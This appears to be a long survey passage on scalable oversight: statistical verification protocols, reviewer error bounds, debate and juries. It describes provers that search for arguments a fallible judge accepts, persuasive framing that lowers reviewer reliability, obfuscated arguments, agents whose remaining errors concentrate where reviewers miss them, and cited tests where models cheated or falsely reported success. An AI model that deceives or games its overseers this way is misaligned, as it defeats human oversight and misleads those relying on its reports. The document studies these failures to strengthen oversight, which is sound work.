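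$$\mathbb{E}[M_m \mid \text{past}] = \frac{M_{m-1}}{\bar q_m}\,\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{past}) \le M_{m-1},$$

so the gambler cannot expect to make money. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance that such a gambler ever multiplies the starting stake by $1/\delta$ to at most $\delta$.

The argument uses only the chance of passing each check given what has already happened, so the rounds don't have to be independent. The prover can adapt its answers and the reviewer can tire, as long as $\bar q_m$ is a valid bound in each round. If the reviewer fixes all the bounds in advance, a false claim passes $n$ checks with probability at most $\bar q_1 \bar q_2 \cdots \bar q_n$. The betting argument also covers a reviewer who sets $q$ round by round in response to the dialogue.

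That freedom is useful because an organiser will want to check entries that look suspicious. In each round, they can draw a random requirement with some probability $\lambda$ and otherwise follow their own hunches. The AI sees the question but is not told whether it came from the random draw. Even if following hunches never uncovers an error, $q = 1 - \lambda/J$ remains valid.

Betting also solves the problem of stopping at a lucky moment. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies this problem for AI systems that generate an answer, check it and revise it. If an evaluator passes a bad answer 5% of the time, a system that produces only bad answers and keeps trying until one passes has a 40% chance of releasing one within ten independent attempts. Cho and Sun calibrate their evidence on labelled or reference data, whereas the organiser's $q$ follows from the list of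 requirements and holds for each individual schedule.

However, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the AI revises a rejected schedule and tries again, the evidence restarts at 1 and a false schedule gets another 5% chance of being accepted. Over ten such attempts, the chance of accepting a false schedule could reach 40%. An organiser who expects ten attempts could set $\delta = 0.5\%$ for each, which would require 57 passed checks per schedule instead of 32.

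### What a true claim has to survive

A true claim can fail because the AI cites the wrong record or because the reviewer misreads the right one. Let $a_m$ be a lower bound on the probability that an honest AI answers adequately in round $m$, and suppose $K$ passed checks are enough to reach the threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr[\text{accept a true claim}] \ge \prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m,$$

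provided the reviewer has time for $K$ rounds. Here too the bounds may depend on a shared history, since each has to hold given everything before it. The reviewer's reliability affects both guarantees. The AI's reliability affects only this one, so soundness requires no trust in the AI.

The product gets small quickly. For the organiser with ten requirements and $c = 0.9$, it guarantees only a 3.4% chance that a flawless schedule passes all 32 checks, even if the AI never makes a mistake. To guarantee an 80% chance of acceptance, the organiser would have to carry out more than 99.2% of checks correctly.

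Real reviewers may do better than these bounds, because the product counts every botched check as a rejection and the soundness bound counts every one as an acceptance. A reviewer would do this badly on both only if their mistakes always reversed the correct result. Someone who errs mainly by skimming and ticking "pass" would reject far fewer true claims than the product allows.

Earlier formulations did not have this problem with long reviews. According to the summary in *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a false claim survives $T$ rounds with probability at most $q^T$, and a true claim fails with probability at most $p^T$, where $p$ is the chance that the reviewer raises another challenge in a round. A true claim fails only if the reviewer still has doubts after every round, so both errors shrink as the review gets longer. If a reviewer can wrongly find a fault, and a single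 fault ends the review, extra rounds make a true claim more likely to fail.

### How long a review should be

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a reviewer who has time for 14 checks. A check carried out correctly passes a false claim at most 20% of the time, and the AI always answers adequately. The reviewer has a 98.5% chance of carrying out the first check correctly, and this chance falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. The goal is to accept a false claim at most 10% of the time and reject a true one at most 20% of the time.

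| Number of checks | False-accept bound | False-reject bound | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 1.5% | No |
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% | Yes |
| 11 | under 0.0001% | 19.9% | Yes |
| 12 | under 0.0001% | 22.0% | No |

Any number of checks from 2 to 11 qualifies. A reviewer who uses the evidence threshold stops after two passed checks, because the evidence value is then about 22, above the threshold of 10. Continuing to five checks cuts the false-accept bound by a factor of about 100 but raises the false-reject bound from 3% to 8%. The extra checks may be worthwhile for a bridge design but probably aren't for a seminar timetable.

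These lengths assume that extra checks don't take effort away from the others. Zhang and colleagues also model a reviewer who divides a fixed amount of effort equally among the checks:

$$c = f(e,\xi)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell}{r(\xi)}\right).$$

Here $e$ is the effort per check, $\xi$ is expertise, and $\ell$ is cognitive load, meaning how much the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. The functions $f$ and $r$ never decrease as effort or expertise grows. Reviews of length 2 to 4 meet the same targets with a total effort of 20 units, and reviews of length 2 to 10 meet them with 180 units. More effort raises the maximum length but not the minimum.

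For some tasks, no protocol length qualifies. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, ten on availability and 90 on overlaps between pairs of sessions. With $c = 0.9$ and $\delta = 5\%$, an organiser needs 332 passed checks when drawing a requirement at random in every round, and 1,663 when doing so in only a fifth of the rounds. An organiser with time for only 20 rounds can reach neither number, so the protocol rejects every schedule, good or bad.

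The main cause is that a random draw rarely finds a lone conflict. Even an organiser who never errs needs 299 draws, about three times the work of checking every requirement once. Zhang and colleagues note that checking every requirement once needs its own error analysis. In a simple version, an organiser with $c = 0.9$ misses a lone conflict up to 10% of the time, and a flawless schedule is guaranteed only a 0.003% chance of passing all 100 checks. At $c = 0.998$, these bounds become 0.2% and 82%. For this task, an organiser gains much more from a tool that makes each comparison almost error-free than from a longer conversation with the AI.

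In some applications, one kind of error matters more than the other. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use AI to filter AI-generated solutions before human experts see them. Valid solutions to hard research problems are rare, so the method first caps the share of valid solutions that the filter may discard, then rejects as many invalid ones as it can. Experts catch the invalid solutions that the filter lets through. An organiser who publishes the schedule after one review has no later check and needs a firm limit on false acceptance.

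### One full check against five small ones

Splitting a review into small checks helps most when each check is likely to expose an error anywhere in the claim. Zhang and colleagues use the example of multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). An AI is given $20 \times 20$ matrices $A$ and $B$ and claims that their product is $C$, with all arithmetic done modulo 101. The reviewer can multiply $A$ by $B$ in full and compare the result with $C$, or use a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977.

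1. Pick a random list $t$ of 20 zeros and ones.
2. Compute $Bt$, multiply the result by $A$, and separately compute $Ct$.
3. Pass the check if $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$ agree.

If $C$ has a wrong entry in row $j$ and column $k$, switching the $k$-th number in $t$ between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two results in position $j$. At most one of the two settings can make that difference zero, so $q = 1/2$. Checking one random entry of $C$ would miss a single wrong entry 399 times out of 400.

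The targets are at most 5% false acceptance and at least 90% true acceptance. Both designs use the same exact-arithmetic tool and the same total effort. Zhang and colleagues assume that the AI answers each small check adequately at least 99% of the time, and that the full multiplication requires no answer from the AI.

| Review | False-accept bound | True-accept bound | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
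| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Four small checks | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Six small checks | 1.7% | 86.6% | No |

A reviewer who does the full multiplication correctly never passes a wrong product. The 6.2% chance of passing one comes entirely from the assumed chance that the reviewer does the multiplication wrongly. Five is the only number of small checks that qualifies.

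This result depends on cognitive loads that Zhang and colleagues chose for illustration. They give the full multiplication a load of 0.20 and the five small checks loads of 0.010 to 0.014, or 0.06 in total. With any load up to 0.157, the full multiplication would meet both targets and the advantage of splitting would disappear. At 0.10, for example, its false-accept bound would be 3.4% and its true-accept bound 96.6%.

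Operation counts give little support for the assumed gap in load. The full multiplication takes 15,600 operations and the five small checks take 11,700, which is 25% fewer, but the assumed load falls by 70%. If load were proportional to arithmetic, each small check would have a load of 0.03. Five of them would then guarantee only 88.7% true acceptance, and no number of small checks would meet both targets. Operation counts are a poor measure of mental strain when a tool does the arithmetic, but nobody has measured the strain directly.

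The 6.2% is also a pessimistic figure for this task. If a reviewer mistypes a number while multiplying the matrices, the result will most likely still differ from the AI's wrong answer, and the reviewer will reject that answer. They would accept it only if they reproduced the AI's error by accident or overlooked the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare what the bounds can guarantee and make no claim about which method has the lower actual error rate.

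Some indirect evidence suggests that narrow checks are easier. Nie and colleagues asked the language model gpt-oss-120b either to judge a whole solution to a research-level mathematics problem or to judge whether one specified error was real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its verdicts separated good items from bad with a score of 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for specified errors. The two scores come from different sets of items, and the reviewer was a model. The evidence about people is less clear, and Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which judgements of single steps varied widely.

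### A failed check need not be final

The penalty for long reviews comes partly from the rule that one failure ends the review. The rule amounts to staking everything on each check, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm" and warn against. A gambler who loses such a bet has nothing left to bet with, however strong the later evidence.

A smaller stake avoids this. Suppose each small matrix check passes with probability 98% if the claim is true and at most 50.5% if it is false, close to the figures in the example. The reviewer could multiply the evidence by $0.98/0.505 \approx 1.94$ after a pass and by $0.02/0.495 \approx 0.04$ after a failure. If the claim is false, the expected evidence never grows, so Ville's inequality still applies. Five straight passes reach the threshold of 20, and a review with one early failure needs ten passes in total.

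With a budget of 11 rounds, this rule accepts a true claim 98.6% of the time, compared with 90.4% when the first failure is final. The false-accept rate is at most 3.6%. Most reviews of true claims still end after five checks, and only those in which something went wrong use the extra rounds. If the reviewer has to spread a fixed amount of effort over all 11 rounds, each check gets less effort and the gain shrinks.

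### Persuasion enters through the bound on mistakes

Soundness holds against every prover only if the bound $c$ also holds against every prover. The bound must hold at every point in the dialogue, after the reviewer has read the AI's latest reply. Zhang and colleagues state that this includes a prover whose replies are accurate but presented in a way that makes the check harder. Holland and colleagues similarly say that, in oversight generally, the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it.

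A test with plain wording would suggest $c = 0.9$ for the mathematical reviewer who accepts a false step five times as often after two pages of fluent algebra. If the prover can choose that version, $c$ can be no higher than 0.5. In terms of the reviewer's acceptance probability $p(s,m)$ for a false step $s$ in the wording $m$,

$$c \le 1 - \max_{s,m} p(s,m).$$

If persuasive presentation lowered the reviewer's reliability from 99% to 50%, the false-accept bound for the five matrix checks would rise from 3.3% to 24%. After five passes, the reviewer would still compute an evidence value above 20 and accept. The theorem's limit on false acceptance depends on an assumed limit on persuasion.

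The same condition rules out repeatable error, because $c$ has to hold for the particular question the reviewer has drawn. Suppose the organiser always forgets that one venue lists its times in another time zone. The chance of correctly checking a requirement that involves this venue is then zero, so the only valid $c$ is zero and passed checks provide no evidence. Dropping those requirements from the list doesn't help, because no check would then catch a conflict among them.

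Experiments alone probably cannot establish $c$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks is no evidence for such a bound. A hostile test can show that a proposed $c$ is too high by finding a presentation that beats it, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

A more promising approach is to design checks in which the prover's words hardly matter. The organiser writes the list before the dialogue and compares entries with the original records. The matrix reviewer can run the whole test on $C$ without talking to the AI. A high $c$ is plausible in both cases because the AI says so little. But when a reviewer asks an AI to explain an inference in a long informal argument, the reviewer has to judge the explanation itself. No list of requirements or random draw supplies $q$, and $c$ depends on how well the AI writes.

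The paper's simulations don't test the assumption, since they used no human participants. In one set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, and the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that chance could explain. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted without changes 32% of the initially false answers and 25% of the initially true ones.

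Haiku chose its own challenges and kept no evidence value, so its error rates aren't estimates of $\delta$. Two sets of instructions to a prover also cover only a small fraction of its possible strategies. Sedoc and colleagues, who ran the experiments with ordinary provers, say the formal guarantees do not transfer to such models.

Zhang and colleagues propose a human study that would compare a single full review, a series of small checks on fixed evidence, and the same small checks with the AI supplying evidence on request. All groups would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions. The comparison could show whether splitting a review makes checking easier for people, and whether talking to the AI adds anything. To test the bound on $c$ as well, the study would need provers that try to make the checks go wrong.

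## Theory of mistakes that a prover can find and reuse

If a judge makes the same mistake every time they read a particular argument, a prover can search for such arguments. For example, 1% of the possible flawed arguments for a false claim might convince a judge on every reading, while the judge always rejects the other 99%.

### Searching for one argument that passes

The prover drafts flawed arguments one after another, tries each on its own model of the judge, and submits the first that passes. If a share $\varepsilon$ of flawed arguments fools the judge, and each draft is a fresh random one, at least one of $N$ drafts works with probability

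$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $N = 300$ drafts, the prover has a 95% chance of finding a flawed argument that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts only one flawed argument in a million, the prover needs three million drafts for the same chance.

Asking the judge again does not help, because the winning argument convinces the judge every time. The judge also has no reason to be suspicious, since the failed drafts stay on the prover's computer. If the judge's errors were independent but occurred at the same rate, a private search would achieve nothing, because every draft would have the same chance of convincing the judge.

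Real drafts aren't random, so a prover that learns from near misses will need fewer drafts than if they were, and one whose drafts all resemble each other may need more. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that picking the best of ten arguments is enough to exploit a judge in some cases.

A prover with unlimited computing power can search every possible text. There are $2^\ell$ texts of $\ell$ bits. If each has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of fooling the judge, the chance that none does is

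$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2^\ell} \le e^{-\varepsilon 2^\ell}.$$

There are about $10^{30}$ texts of 100 bits, roughly the length of one English sentence, so the judge is safe only if $\varepsilon$, the chance that a given text fools it, is far below $10^{-30}$. If the judge's answers are fixed, its soundness error on a given false claim is either 0 or 1, because the prover will send a text that fools the judge if one exists. The definition of NP requires this error to be 0 for every false claim, which a high average score does not guarantee.

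Average accuracy does matter when the prover has a limited budget. To keep the risk below $\delta$ when the prover can try $N$ drafts, $\varepsilon$ must be at most about $\delta/N$. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* leaves open what level of systematic error is low enough, and this formula gives a rough answer for single certificates. If the prover can try a million drafts and the developer tolerates a 1% risk, $\varepsilon$ must be $10^{-8}$ or less. Testing could hardly establish that, because the judge would have to reject about 300 million randomly chosen flawed arguments in a row to show it with 95% confidence.

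### Retrying without intent to deceive

Many AI systems run a similar search, though not to mislead anyone. A model generates candidate solutions, a verifier such as a set of software tests accepts or rejects each one, and the system returns a candidate that passed. Many wrong answers still pass when correct ones are rare.

Suppose 1% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 90 correct ones and 495 wrong ones pass. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

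$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.009}{0.0585} \approx 15\%.$$

More candidates don't raise this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact probability that a system returns a correct answer when it picks at random among the accepted ones. Let $a$ be the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted at all. With $N$ independent candidates,

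$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

| Candidates | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the system returns a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 15.4% |

A prover that wants a false claim accepted would discard the correct candidates, so its 300 attempts would almost always end with the verifier accepting a wrong answer. Greater ability makes an honest generator's accepted answers more reliable. If half of its candidates are correct, 95% of the accepted ones are correct. But a more able deceiver finds the verifier's mistakes sooner.

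*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from language models, noted that software tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can pass wrong code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry programming tasks until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that code against a much larger set of hidden tests. When weaker models' code passed the ordinary tests, it failed the hidden ones more often. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because their accepted answers were less accurate than GPT-4o's first answers.

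Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to accepted wrong answers, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. A system solves its easy tasks early, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where wrong candidates far outnumber right ones. In the example above, returning nothing is better once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a fifth of the reward for a right one. For some weak models and high penalties, the best number of attempts was zero.

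Later work made the analysis more exact. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one, given the verifier's error rates and how well the generator covers good answers. Iyengar's formula covers verifiers whose mistakes repeat, the case that matters most for a fallible judge.

### When asking again lowers accuracy

Iyengar gives every candidate its own probability $q$ of passing a single call to the judge. Repeated calls on the same candidate are independent and have the same $q$, so a majority vote over many calls accepts every candidate whose $q$ is above one half.

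At the same 5% false-accept rate, taking a majority vote over many calls to the judge can therefore help or hurt. Suppose the judge accepts each correct answer 90% of the time. If 12.5% of wrong answers each fool the judge 40% of the time and the rest never do, the majority vote rejects every wrong answer and accepts every correct one, so the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 15.4% to 100%. If instead 6.25% of wrong answers each fool the judge 80% of the time and the rest never do, the majority vote accepts all of that 6.25%. The false-accept rate then rises to 6.25%, and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 15.4% to 13.9%.

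Iyengar proves that voting lowers this share when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Here the factors are 1.25 and 1.11. Language models acting as judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

The difference would be even larger for a prover that searches. It cannot find an argument that the majority accepts in the 40% case, but in the 80% case it has a 95% chance of finding one within 47 drafts. A test that records only the average false-accept rate would give the two judges the same score.

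### What a panel cannot outvote

A majority vote gives the wrong answer on exactly those questions that mislead most of the voters. As panels drawn from a large population grow, their error rate approaches the share of questions that more than half of the population gets wrong.

If reviewers are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, a majority of 25 is wrong about once in six million questions. If 3% of questions mislead everyone and the remaining errors are independent, each reviewer can still be right on 90% of questions, but the panel is wrong on 3% whether it has 25 members or 25,000.

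Checking the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum note, makes this point about the evidence for a claim in a debate, and works out how little correlation is enough. If each vote is wrong with probability $p$ and any two votes have error correlation $\rho$, then $n$ votes reduce random variation only as much as

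$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.01$, this number never exceeds 100. The note's author had no expert check the argument, but it uses only standard inequalities. One of them, Cantelli's, shows that the error of a very large panel can be as high as

$$\frac{\rho p(1-p)}{\rho p(1-p) + (\tfrac12 - p)^2}.$$

For $p = 10\%$ and $\rho = 0.01$, that is 0.56%. A hundred independent votes with that error rate would almost never produce a wrong majority, so the effective number of votes may make a panel look safer than it is.

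Correlations between AI judges are much larger than 0.01. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Choosing among the nine answers could not have corrected these mistakes. About half of them were of the same kind, with the models reporting a contradiction where there was none.

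Choosing more varied judges may not help if the difficulty lies in the task. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that judges without a reference answer share a blind spot whenever verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. It proposes making the judge commit to an answer before seeing the candidate answer. This limits how far the candidate answer can sway the judge, but it requires judges who can solve the problem unaided, and they are the ones who need a prover least.

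### Judge hacking and the case for juries

Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for an AI learning to exploit a judge's biases. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) analyses this problem in debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result of that analysis, which is that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win and a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

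In a recursive debate, the two sides narrow their dispute to one small claim for the judge to decide. If Alice's original claim is false, an honest Bob can narrow the dispute to a small claim that is also false. But Alice chooses how to split the original claim. If she finds a split in which the only false small claim is one that the judge always gets wrong, Bob loses even if he plays perfectly.

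A prover can find and reuse a judge's mistakes even when the judge's average error rate is low. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that trained debaters may concentrate on strange questions mostly within that 1%. Developers can observe which questions their debaters produce, but they need correct answers to measure the judge's error rate on those questions, and further training can change the questions again.

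A jury makes the prover's search harder if its members have different blind spots. If five jurors each fall for 1% of flawed arguments, independently of one another, only about one flawed argument in 100,000 will fool the three needed for a majority. Against a single judge, the prover needs about 300 drafts for a 95% chance of success. Against these five jurors, if it knows them all, it needs around 300,000, which is still feasible for a fast AI.

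Drawing the jurors at random after the prover has submitted its argument works better. Let $w(m)$ be the share of a large pool of people who fall for the argument $m$. Whether a given person falls for $m$ is fixed, but the prover can't know who will be drawn, so each juror errs with probability $w(m)$. The formulas for independent error then apply, except that the prover chooses $m$. If no argument fools more than 2% of the pool, a panel of three accepts a false claim at most 0.12% of the time, however long the prover searched. If some argument fools 60% of the pool, a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely.

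So a jury is only as good as its response to the most persuasive argument the prover can find, and trials with ordinary arguments may reveal little about that response. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case crucial, and they predict that majority voting will preserve a bias most jurors share, as it did in the uniform panels of language models Carro and colleagues tested. They leave open questions such as how to weigh jurors' confidence, how much diversity a jury needs, whether its members should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI judges.

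The rule for combining verdicts matters when only a minority of jurors is unreliable. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted juror can shift a plain average of scores by any amount, whereas a robust average tolerates corruption of up to half the jury. That guarantee does not cover an argument that misleads most jurors.

### Errors that survive review

A prover's mistakes can collect where the judge is likely to miss them even if the prover isn't trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training for human approval has much the same effect as deliberate deception. They examine a plan in which AI agents research whether the next AI model is safe, and people or agents combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own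 goals).

Much of that research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and that humans systematically misjudge. One example is deciding whether a model's honesty in a test is evidence of its honesty in use. When developers train agents on reviewers' ratings of such work, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. They have no incentive to avoid the others, and a mistake that makes the work look better may even earn a higher rating. The remaining mistakes are therefore mostly ones that reviewers miss.

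Suppose agents make 100 mistakes per thousand papers, and reviewers can see 90 of them. Training cuts the visible mistakes to 5 but doesn't reduce the 10 invisible ones. The papers are now much better, because the total has fallen from 100 to 15. But reviewers who still believe they catch 90% of mistakes will find 5 and conclude that fewer than one is left, when there are 10.

Bowkis and colleagues expect other features of AI research to make review harder. Agents may make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Some of the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't follow, and the volume of work may force reviewers to hurry.

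The argument is stronger on where errors will concentrate than on how many there will be. If training also makes agents better researchers, invisible mistakes should become rarer too. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could end up with more errors than human work. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes misrepresent their work when they cannot do a task, but not how many errors go unseen, because the testers caught all of these.

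In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers miss. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments and then the theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable AI can't rely on such corrections, because a developer may deploy a dangerous model based on an overconfident assessment before anyone finds the mistake.

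### Adding up correlated evidence

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but they may all fail at once if they assume the same theory of how AI agents behave and that theory is wrong.

To put numbers on this, suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, with all ten papers in hand, there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers carry no information. The probability of scheming becomes

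$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 5\%,$$

which is about fifty times higher. Ten more papers built on the same theory would hardly change it.

Agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases too. Some dependencies are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others can't be found by comparing papers two at a time. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together they determine the third.

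Bowkis and colleagues consider basing the assessment on a few key papers, which would leave fewer correlations to model but require the assessor to trust the agent that picked the papers. They see more promise in methods from forecasting and safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

### An opponent who points out the flaw

So far the prover has mostly argued unopposed, and supporters of debate can answer that an equally able opponent could point out the prover's errors. A reviewer who would miss a subtle error in a long proof may well see it once someone points to the line and explains the problem. The relevant flaws are then those that the judge fails to recognise even after a good explanation, and these may be far fewer than the flaws the judge misses alone.

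An opponent is especially useful when a false claim takes several errors to defend. Suppose the judge fails to recognise 1% of flaws even after the opponent explains them. If an argument needs only one flaw, 300 drafts are again enough for the prover. If it needs three unrelated flaws, the prover needs about three million drafts, because the opponent can attack any flaw the judge would recognise, and the argument survives only if the judge would miss all three. Some experimental evidence also favours having an opponent. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, stronger provers misled an untrained judge more often than weaker ones in consultancy, where there is no opponent, but not in debate. However, debate barely outperformed averaging several of the judge's own verdicts.

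This defence fails if the judge doesn't understand the objection, because exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). Irving and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem, in which Bob's objection relies on a premise that both AIs accept and the human doesn't. Alice has no reason to defend a premise she isn't disputing, so the judge may never hear why it is true. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, likewise find that debate outperforms consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

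Bob may also be unable to find the flaw. Li and colleagues note that identifying a false subclaim can take far more computation than creating one. For example, Alice can multiply two secret 300-digit primes and claim that the product has exactly three prime factors. She knows this is false, but to show it Bob would have to factor a 600-digit number, and no publicly known method can do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater spreads the difficulty over so many subclaims that the opponent cannot tell which of them is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol to prevent this. Its guarantee that an honest prover can win holds only if the argument is stable, and the forum note on correlated evidence points out that the paper's method for making arguments stable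 requires independent evidence for each subclaim. The judge's answers cannot confirm that the evidence is independent.

An opponent can also exploit the judge's mistakes. If a judge always rejects the same one in a thousand correct steps, a flawless proof of 10,000 steps contains about ten of them, and a dishonest Bob who knows the judge can attack one to get the proof rejected. Adding an opponent therefore protects against accepting false claims, but always at the risk that a dishonest opponent will search for correct steps the judge rejects. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes hacking the judge as the default outcome of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict what the players can do.

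Correlated evidence poses a different problem, because Bob may have no false subclaim to point to. Even if he finds that each of the ten safety papers is correct, he can object that they all rely on one theory, and an attentive judge will see that this matters. But the judge must then decide how likely the theory is to be wrong and how much of the evidence would be lost if it were. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols have no satisfactory way to settle this, because the protocols break a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on each other.

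## Protocols proved to tolerate a small share of wrong answers

Most of the classical theorems fail once a computation relies on human judgement, even if the judge never makes a mistake. The proof of IP = PSPACE needs a full description of the computation, which the prover and verifier turn into algebra and test at random points. Nobody can describe a person's judgement that fully. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1994 paper by Richard Chang and colleagues for the result that IP = PSPACE fails for computations that call a black box. MIP = NEXP, the matching theorem for several provers who cannot talk to each other, also fails for these computations.

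Suppose, for example, that an AI claims people would answer yes to every one of 10,000 questions. If the claim is true, the verifier asks people 100 of the questions and accepts. Now suppose that people would answer no to one question, picked at random. A cheating prover can behave exactly as it would if the claim were true, so the verifier detects the error only if it asks that question. It therefore accepts the false claim 99% of the time. To reduce this to one third, it would have to ask at least 6,667 questions. Changing the format of the proof doesn't reduce the number of human judgements needed. This is true even of the special encoding used in the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a proof by reading only a few of its bits.

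In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no single-prover system can efficiently verify every computation that calls a black box. Chen and colleagues explain the intuition that if the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help, and the cheating prover in the example needs no special power. Debate avoids the problem if Bob is honest, because he can name the one question to which people would say no.

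One way around the impossibility is to assume that the black box has algebraic structure. If its answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the verifier in Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one query. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a polynomial with even one false answer differs from the correct one almost everywhere. Any database can be encoded as such a polynomial. However, the verifier's query is a random point in a large number system, and it almost never corresponds to a question that a person could read.

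### Spot checks on a robust computation

When the oracle represents human judgement, Chen and colleagues instead require the computation to be $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change.

The prover draws up a list of the answers that it says people would give, and shows that this list leads to the claimed output. If the output is false, more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the list must be false too, since fewer false answers would not have changed the output. A verifier who puts $t$ randomly chosen questions to people misses all the false answers with probability at most

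$$(1-\varepsilon)^t \le e^{-\varepsilon t}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, 90 spot checks bring this below 1%, whether the computation asks a thousand questions or a billion.

The prover must commit to its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could lie only about the unchecked entries. The verifier must also confirm that the list leads to the output without reading the whole list. Chen and colleagues solve both problems in two ways.

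In the more efficient protocol, the prover computes a short fingerprint of the list with a hash tree, a cryptographic tool that lets it reveal any single entry later but not change one. It then uses a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 to prove that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the output. The verifier asks the prover to reveal $2/\varepsilon$ random entries and has people check them. The protocol takes a constant number of rounds, but it is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography.

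The other protocol withstands provers with unlimited computing power, but its verifier does more work. It uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which a verifier reads a few entries of a long string and rejects if the string is far from every acceptable one. The protocol still needs about $1/\varepsilon$ human judgements when the questions don't depend on earlier answers, and roughly $d/\varepsilon$ when they come in $d$ levels, each depending on the answers before it.

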